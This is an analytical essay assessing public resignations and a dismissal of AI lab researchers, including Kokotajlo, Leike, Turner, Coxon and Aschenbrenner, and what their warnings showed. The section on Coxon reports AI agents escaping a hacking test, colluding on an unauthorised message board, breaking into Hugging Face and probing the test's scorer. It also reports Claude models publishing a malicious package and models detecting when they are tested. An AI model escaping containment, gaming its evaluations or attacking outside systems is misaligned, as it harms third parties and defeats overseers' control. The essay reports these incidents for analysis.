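Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance and quit in April 2024. On his forum profile, he gives his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He offered no particular incident to support this prediction about the company's conduct.

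Kokotajlo drew attention mainly because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. When a forum user, simeon_c, proposed raising money to reward him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that the family had about $15 left for every $85 he had given up. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

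About five weeks after he quit, OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity, so he kept his. He could not have known this would happen when he refused, so his willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

In June he helped to organise the Right to Warn letter. According to Platformer, his only specific complaint in The New York Times' report on the letter concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some employees thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to it before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied. Helen Toner later testified that GPT-4 had reached users in India without the approval of a joint safety board, and she appears to have meant the same release. If so, a second insider supported his complaint under oath, though both were describing Microsoft's conduct from OpenAI's side.

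In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Outsiders can check part of this count because the article names eight who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two leaders of the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what could be published. He had left four months earlier and was probably relying partly on friends who still worked there. OpenAI responded with the same general statement about its safety record that it had given the press in June, and did not address the headcount or the claim about publishing.

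Kokotajlo and William Saunders then criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill on the risks of advanced AI. They wrote in a letter quoted by The Decoder that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its systems safely and honestly.

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI agents surpass people at "everything" around the end of 2027. According to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he clarified that November that his median estimate for AGI, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, had moved to the 2030s. A wrong date would count against him as a forecaster but would be weak evidence about whether he was right to distrust OpenAI.

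### Jan Leike

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Sutskever called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he would work on a project that meant a lot to him. Fortune (2024) took this to mean that he was not leaving over safety. But OpenAI had not yet withdrawn its exit terms, so his praise is poor evidence of what he thought.

Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." A few days later he explained why in a series of posts, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *OpenAI*. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for "quite some time" and thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. Newspapers repeated his line that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that for several months his team had sometimes been "struggling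 for compute" (computing power), which made its research harder and harder to do. He did not mention OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. An unnamed member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of that 20 percent.

thezvi treats this as confirmation that OpenAI broke its word, but that goes too far. It depends on one anonymous source, and because the promise covered four years, OpenAI could turn down requests in the first year and still make up the difference later. The narrower claim, that the team was short of computing power, is probably true. Leike ran the team and would have known which requests failed, and Saunders later swore that its leaders had struggled to get resources.

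Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and "we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer reply describing their efforts to raise awareness of AGI's risks, the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely and the company's new framework for dangerous capabilities. They added that it would be fine if safety requirements delayed future releases. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power, although it was the easiest one for them to rebut if it was false.

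OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike joined Anthropic later that month and continued the same kind of research there. He had criticised OpenAI just before joining its competitor, which could be read cynically. The move also fits his stated reason for leaving, since he had written that he joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this work.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

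Two researchers published very different resignations in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted letter on X. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

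He came closest to criticising Anthropic in his remark about pressure, but he didn't name a decision, a product or a person, and Anthropic could have agreed with it without admitting fault. The letter told readers more about his state of mind than about the company. His plans make it unlikely that he wrote it to impress another technology company.

Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in The New York Times two days later. She objected to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", she wrote, and she feared that OpenAI would follow Facebook's example and exploit it. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to drop those promises eventually, because it was building a business with "strong incentives to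 override its own rules", but she did not claim that it was already breaking those promises.

Her case is easier to assess than Sharma's because the advertisements and the promises are both public. Like Suchir Balaji's essay on copyright, her argument does not depend on anything she saw at work. If OpenAI starts selling advertisers influence over answers, she will have been right. If it keeps to its rules for many years despite the income it could earn by breaking them, she was probably too pessimistic.

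### Alex Turner

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, after working on AI safety there for more than two years. In July he published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a long account that gives dates for most of what he did.

Turner began in January by looking for a way to stop Google from selling cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed two people that month. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Turner then concentrated on keeping Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic had rejected.

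His plan centred on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred departing engineers but not Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition he wrote asking Dean to act, and in March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times later reported that Google researchers' signatures on the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about the company.

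Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page framework for military contracts. It ruled out AI that chose targets without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on each contract and could delay it by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this to Google's AI staff in a yearly report.

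Dean did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the framework directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who said an answer would take months. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon came out on 27 April, and Turner heard about it in a group chat just before midnight.

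Turner wrote that the deal had no restrictions against "killer robots" or mass surveillance. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) repeats this without qualification. According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But it also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner made the same distinction while still at Google, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and he explains in his essay that the wording is not binding. "No enforceable restrictions" would therefore be more accurate than "no restrictions".

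Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that Google told Business Insider it had been receptive to Turner's ideas. In May, Google had said that it still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may have listened to Turner, but it adopted none of his proposals in a form that outsiders can see. Its support for the consensus also doesn't bind the Pentagon, as a contract term would.

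Readers can check much of Turner's account, because Dean's pledge, his signature on the brief, the framework and both versions of Google's AI principles are public. Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from the principles in February 2025, though Hassabis later insisted that nothing about them had changed. In a note to readers of *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner acknowledged that they could not verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly". He guessed that Dean had never threatened to resign, because he thought such a threat would have won at least one binding provision. But the Pentagon could have refused every binding provision even if Dean had made the threat.

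In August 2026 Dean left to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In a note added to his essay, Turner praised Dean for honouring the pledge but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the deal.

### The complaint that the warnings are thin

Platformer complained in June 2024 that people who signed letters like *A Right to Warn* failed to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions, and said little about what safe development would look like. Almost two years later, Tech Brew criticized employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". Many AI researchers doubt that AGI is close or that it threatens humanity, and a resignation that only repeats the fear gives them no reason to reconsider.

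The usual reply is that insiders have promised not to say more. Kokotajlo and Saunders told TIME that the confidentiality agreements at leading AI companies were so broad that speaking was risky even for people free to criticise. In the forum thread about Kokotajlo's equity, one user wrote that former employees who are unsure what a contract covers tend to share almost nothing. Another, who had signed several of OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for short jobs and visits, found them reasonable because they did not cover what he learned elsewhere. Both may be right, since full-time researchers probably sign stricter terms than visitors.

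Confidentiality can explain why a warning lacks detail, but it can't substitute for the detail, because an insider with nothing to report could give the same explanation. It also explains more in some cases than in others. Leike was able to mention the shortage of computing power, and Hitzig could criticise a public decision without revealing secrets. Turner named executives, dates and contract terms. He left out some material that would have helped his argument, mostly because he had decided not to quote private remarks without permission. Confidentiality is a better explanation for Kokotajlo's caution in 2024 than for the lack of detail in Sharma's letter, which was mainly about his values and the state of the world.

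In May 2024, one sceptic argued in a post quoted by thezvi that if Leike and Sutskever really thought OpenAI might destroy humanity, they would have broken their agreements instead of posting cryptic messages. That follows only if people are either certain of disaster or not worried at all. Someone who sees a modest chance of catastrophe years from now has good reason to stay out of court and remain employable in the field. Judging by their restraint, though, they probably hadn't seen an immediate danger that disclosure would have prevented.

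### Turnover, careers and what leaving cost

AI researchers change jobs often, and most do so without accusing anyone. In the month Turner left Google DeepMind, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the design behind most language models, announced that he was also leaving the lab, for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was going to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Half of xAI's founders had left by the week Sharma and Hitzig resigned, and the two most recent to leave said friendly goodbyes.

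Counts of departing safety staff mean little unless they are compared with departures among other staff. thezvi lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI in six months and calls this a lot, considering that the Superalignment team had about 20 members. But OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, and a third, Kokotajlo, worked on governance. Kokotajlo later estimated that 14 of about 30 safety staff had left. That estimate would be more informative if anyone knew how many of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months.

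There is some reason to suspect that a public resignation helps a person's next career. Kokotajlo's refusal of OpenAI's terms earned him admiration within AI safety and an offer to raise money for him. One user in the thread argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should be ineligible to lead in the field. Such approval can help someone who wants to work in AI policy. But refusing was a poor bargain financially, and even simeon_c doubted that donors could replace everything Kokotajlo had lost.

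Leike's case is the hardest to judge on this ground because he went straight to a rival and it is unclear what equity, if any, he put at risk. But leading researchers such as Shazeer and Jumper have moved to competitors without criticising the companies they left, so Leike did not need his posts to get the job.

Turner had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and did not look for offers elsewhere, although people who move between leading AI companies can often collect a large bonus. "I'm unemployed right now," he wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He also admitted that he would probably have stayed only "a few more months" if Google had not signed the deal, so it may have affected when he left more than whether he left. Sharma wanted to leave the industry, at least for a time. Hitzig left over a policy that was expected to make OpenAI money,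 but what she gave up by leaving is not publicly known.

These sacrifices make it hard to dismiss the statements as advertisements for their authors, whether or not the authors were right about their employers.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements is the clearest change in company practice connected with any of these resignations. Vox's report named Kokotajlo as a former employee who had been prepared to lose his equity by refusing to sign. The contracts Vox published soon afterwards probably put more pressure on OpenAI, but his refusal had helped to show that the threat to employees' equity mattered.

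After Leike left, OpenAI created a safety and security committee to advise the board on important decisions. In August 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, as a director. Both steps dealt with oversight, whereas Leike had asked for more resources for research. The team he had wanted them for no longer existed, though according to Goldman, some of its remaining members continued similar projects on other teams.

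Google kept its Pentagon contract. Turner acknowledges that the company stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, but nothing shows that his campaign was the cause. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, also resigned over the Pentagon deal, telling colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, became the latest to leave. She told Biddle (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026) that she objected to Google's existing military contracts with the United States and Israel.

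## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than any of the earlier resignations, although he disclosed no secret and accused nobody of breaking the law. Members of Congress were arguing about it within two days, and four weeks later he testified to the New York City Council. The public was probably more willing to listen because OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company that July.

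### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them away from real targets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

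METR published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

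The attack shows that a company can lose control of its agents and take days to notice. It is only indirect evidence for the much larger disaster that Coxon fears, because it does not show that the agents had any purpose beyond the test.

Anthropic had similar failures. Gonzales describes four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking exercises that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first said that the models had apparently taken the real systems for part of the exercise. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, it admitted that this was too strong, because Claude had discounted signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, so it is unlikely to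 have started the search in response to his resignation.

Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot in his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He also told Axios that it was now "just a daily fact" that models can detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently during tests, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The growing difficulty of monitoring models and the pressure to win finally made him leave. METR's report came out 13 days before he resigned, but he does not seem to have cited it, and it is unclear whether it influenced him.

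### His career, and what he told his managers

Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He says he spent three years at the two companies combined. His job was to make models more capable, which gave him a good view of how fast they were improving but less insight into the safety teams' work or executives' plans.

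Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview carried by To Vima, that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, so moving to a third company would not have helped.

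There is no public account of Coxon taking these concerns to his managers first, as all six of AIWI's named insiders did, so Anthropic may have had no chance to answer him privately. A manager could have done little about his main demand, though, since it required Anthropic's competitors to slow down too. Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, so the concern itself is unlikely to have surprised the company's leadership.

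### The posts and their audience

Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. A self-improving system would do the research to build its own successor, which would build the next one. Coxon later told AFP that this could squeeze decades of AI research into months. People would have less time to understand each new system just as the systems became more dangerous.

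In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives voiced fears in private that they toned down for the press. These claims about what people in the industry believe are easier to check than the prediction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, though he was thinking of the next ten years. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI. The fear was thus fairly common in the field before Coxon wrote, but there is less support for his deadline of 2030.

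The post's view count kept rising after reaching 100 million on the first night. Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the count had passed 150 million by the next day. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* put it at about 171 million in under a week. X counts views rather than people, so the total may include the same person several times.

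Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's posts about OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's letter drew roughly a million in two days. He thinks the timing mattered more than the argument. Polls showed public opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one built locally. Forlini adds that the Hugging Face attack had given people an example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

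Lichtenberg also points to the availability cascade, a term the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, Coxon's 171 million views are no reason to believe him over Sharma.

The timing of his departure is better evidence, at least of his sincerity, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This countered a common suspicion that talk of all-powerful AI is a form of advertising. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which later caused him trouble.

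### What he accused Anthropic of, and its reply

Coxon wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake for civilisation, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law, hiding a test result or punishing anyone who objected. In an interview with WIRED, quoted by Gonzales, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and said he did not believe it was currently cutting corners.

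This would be hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but he seems to have considered taking part in the race irresponsible however carefully a company ran its tests. He thought it arrogant for a private company to start an "endgame" on humanity's behalf. He also thought that people in the industry were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify continuing.

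Anthropic did not comment immediately, but later told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the benefits and dangers of advanced AI, and pointed to its research into how models reach their decisions. It also argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate on developing and releasing powerful models, which was much the same as what Coxon wanted.

The disagreement is over what a company should do until such an agreement exists. Anthropic's defenders can argue that if the most careful developer stops, a less careful one will take the lead. Coxon's posts suggest that this reasoning requires great confidence that there is no better option, and he thought coordination had become more feasible since the Hugging Face attack. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how OpenAI or a Chinese company would respond if Anthropic stopped.

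### The reaction in Congress

In the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports that Coxon "kicked off the frenzy" of statements that followed, and that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. These reactions came so soon after the posts that Coxon probably prompted many of them, helped by the Anthropic employees who backed him.

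Most of the proposals did not come from Coxon. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut an AI system down. He had also privately suggested a select committee on AI, an idea Senator Ruben Gallego took up publicly.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had introduced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, but Sanders wrote after the resignation that they would introduce it soon. Even if the newspaper got the date wrong, its report suggests that they had planned the bill before Coxon's posts.

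Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. But this member also supported a select committee, partly to avoid assigning staff to learn about AI. No federal law is known to have resulted from the September reaction.

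### The chief executives' calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Newmoney's *Πρώην ερευνητής της Anthropic* describes it as an essay of nearly 4,000 words that asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman agreed about the pace and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

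Amodei's essay came after Coxon's resignation, but there is no evidence that Coxon prompted it. Amodei had already urged a slower pace and signed the July letter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown on 6 September, two days before Coxon's posts. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work because of the summer's hacking incidents. The outcry may have made Amodei publish sooner or write more forcefully.

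By November, Coxon was no longer impressed. He said the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees would not leave in large numbers. If he is right about the motive, resignations like his have some influence on company policy, or at least on what executives say about it.

### The New York City Council hearing

Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify about a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon appeared in person on 5 October at her request. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely.

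Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to the New York City Council hearing where Coxon testified. OpenAI, Meta and Google sent policy staff. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

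Coxon was blunter than he had been in September. The Wall Street Journal's Dugan reported that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI if nothing changed, and that he called the companies "extremely reckless". He also testified that, from what he had seen at both companies, their safeguards were inadequate for the speed of development. This need not contradict his earlier remark that Anthropic was not cutting corners, because a company can follow its own rules even when they are too weak.

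Coxon's testimony was slightly more detailed. According to Newmoney, he said that OpenAI had set milestones for an automated AI researcher in about 2027 or 2028 and was on or ahead of schedule. OpenAI had already published a target of March 2028 a month earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026). Coxon also said that AI already writes much of the code and that people check it less thoroughly than they used to, which was closer to first-hand evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic could confirm or refute this from their own records, but neither immediately responded to questions about his testimony.

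Menin asked the company representatives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know it, and that a 1, 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. Her answer conceded a lot to Coxon's side, because if even 1 percent is too much and OpenAI doesn't know the real figure, the company needs some other justification for continuing. Dwyer's justification was that as many people as possible should benefit from the technology.

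Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported safeguards, including outside evaluators. Coxon thought the kill switch the council was considering might help for a while, but that only a slowdown in building the most advanced models would be enough.

Coxon's resignation clearly led to his invitation, but not as clearly to the bills. Dugan traces lawmakers' growing concern to OpenAI's July disclosure and the incidents that followed, and neither he nor The Business Times credits Coxon with any of the council's proposals.

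### "Blood money" and the months since

On 9 November Coxon spoke at Stanford University, where the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," he answered, and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, but did not name any.

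Coxon's shares give him less of a motive to mislead than the exchange might suggest. The slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value, and he has criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. But because he asks other researchers to reconsider their careers, he should expect questions about what he would give up himself.

He also told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back to an AI company.

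Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on self-improving AI. He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to let AI build its own successors and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he intends to work for a nonprofit. He would have preferred to do safety research, but he thought there was too little time for it and had come to see the problem as political.

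### No facts, no remedy, four months

Most of Coxon's critics objected that he had given the public nothing to check. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected this to lead to bad policy. The critics have a point, since Turner and Leike had both been more specific about their employers.

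One reply is that Coxon did not need to reveal secrets to make his argument. The companies had already published reports showing that their agents could escape and attack real systems, and these were stronger evidence than anything he could have posted from memory. He added a statement about what people inside the companies believed, which colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed. Forlini herself saw some value in his vagueness, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to bring proof.

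She was less fair to claim that he offered no remedy. Coxon's original posts favoured agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin with limits on self-improvement and that international agreements might follow. These proposals leave out the hard parts, such as who would check compliance, but they give legislators a starting point.

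Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* challenged Coxon's claim that no other human activity was as dangerous, and mentioned a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. The claim was careless because Coxon would have to show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he did not try to do so in his posts.

Coxon also spent only four months at Anthropic, so he can only have seen a small part of its safety work. His time there covered the summer of 2026, when the company was dealing with its own hacking incidents, and he could compare it with OpenAI, where he had worked for years. The short stay should lower confidence in his praise of Anthropic as much as in his criticism.

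### Whether he blew the whistle

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said he was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. Krietzberg is right if whistleblowing is defined as revealing such information. Coxon came closest to doing that when he described what executives feared in private, but he named nobody.

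Near and Miceli's definition leaves more room for argument. Coxon addressed part of his thread to researchers at AI companies, who could act by refusing to take part in the race. But he and Anthropic disagree about whether a lawful race is illegitimate, so the definition can't settle the argument.

If "whistleblower" also covers people who warn of danger, it fits Coxon's October testimony better than his posts. He warned legislators about a danger while they were considering bills on it. But he had little to tell them that they could not have already read, and "public resignation" is still the more accurate name for what he did in September. The label could also matter financially, because one of the council's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the penalties. Coxon has not reported any violations.

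## Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says he would have received only a warning if he had not earlier sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. Unlike Jacob Coxon, he took his concern to colleagues, executives and directors, and gave his account publicly only after OpenAI fired him. Most of what outsiders know comes from a podcast interview he gave two months later, to which OpenAI has responded in a few sentences.

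### The memo

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19, and joined OpenAI in 2023. That year he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought "egregiously insufficient to protect against the theft of model weights" or key algorithmic secrets by foreign actors. He described the memo in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The memo does not seem to be public.

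OpenAI spends heavily on computing power to train a model, but a thief who copies the weights can run it without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring. Algorithmic secrets, the methods behind the training, are harder to guard because an employee can memorize them. A rival with enough computers could use them to train its own models.

In 2024 it was unclear how much harm a stolen model could do. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, says that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned her company's latest technology. Her view became less reassuring in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because anyone who stole a model that capable could choose its targets. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about future models.

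Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security is plausible. A hacker got into the staff forum in early 2023. Executives told employees that April but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was missing. William Saunders later said under oath that there were times when hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. However, neither example involves a foreign government, the threat Aschenbrenner had in mind.

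### His account of the dismissal

Aschenbrenner first showed the memo to a few colleagues and executives, and says most of them found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors. Within days he learned that executives were very unhappy, apparently because the directors had started pressing them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning. He says the HR representative told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

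The blogger thezvi calls this reply absurd in *OpenAI #8*. A company might reasonably object to a memo that cast suspicion on its Chinese employees, and The New York Times noted that OpenAI cannot legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality. But a memo can warn about a foreign government without accusing any colleague, and without the text, nobody can tell whether this memo accused anyone.

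It is also unclear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The New York Times took it to be the forum hack. But OpenAI's staff had heard about the hack by April 2023, and Aschenbrenner was an original member of the Superalignment team, which the company did not announce until July. He could have written the memo a few weeks before the hack only if he joined OpenAI months before that announcement. Patel's transcript once linked to an item about the incident, but it now has a footnote explaining that the link was to the wrong one.

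In November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman, almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting him and demanding that the directors resign. Aschenbrenner refused, though he says he was pressured to sign. He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board.

In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner in a conversation that, he says, quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI, how secure it needed to be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues, searched his files and messages, and fired him.

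The main charge was the leak, but Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who he had sent the document to, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. For example, he had told someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project. He says the company told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning."

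OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his first equity was due to vest. It still offered him the equity, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused so that he could speak freely. Like Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal, this suggests he was sincere. thezvi suspects that OpenAI timed the firing to put pressure on him. But companies often offer departing employees money they have not earned in return for a signature, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that such terms might be more acceptable in a severance agreement.

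### What OpenAI has said

The Information first reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relying on one unnamed person. OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning. The Information could not establish what either man had leaked. Silicon UK repeated its report that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

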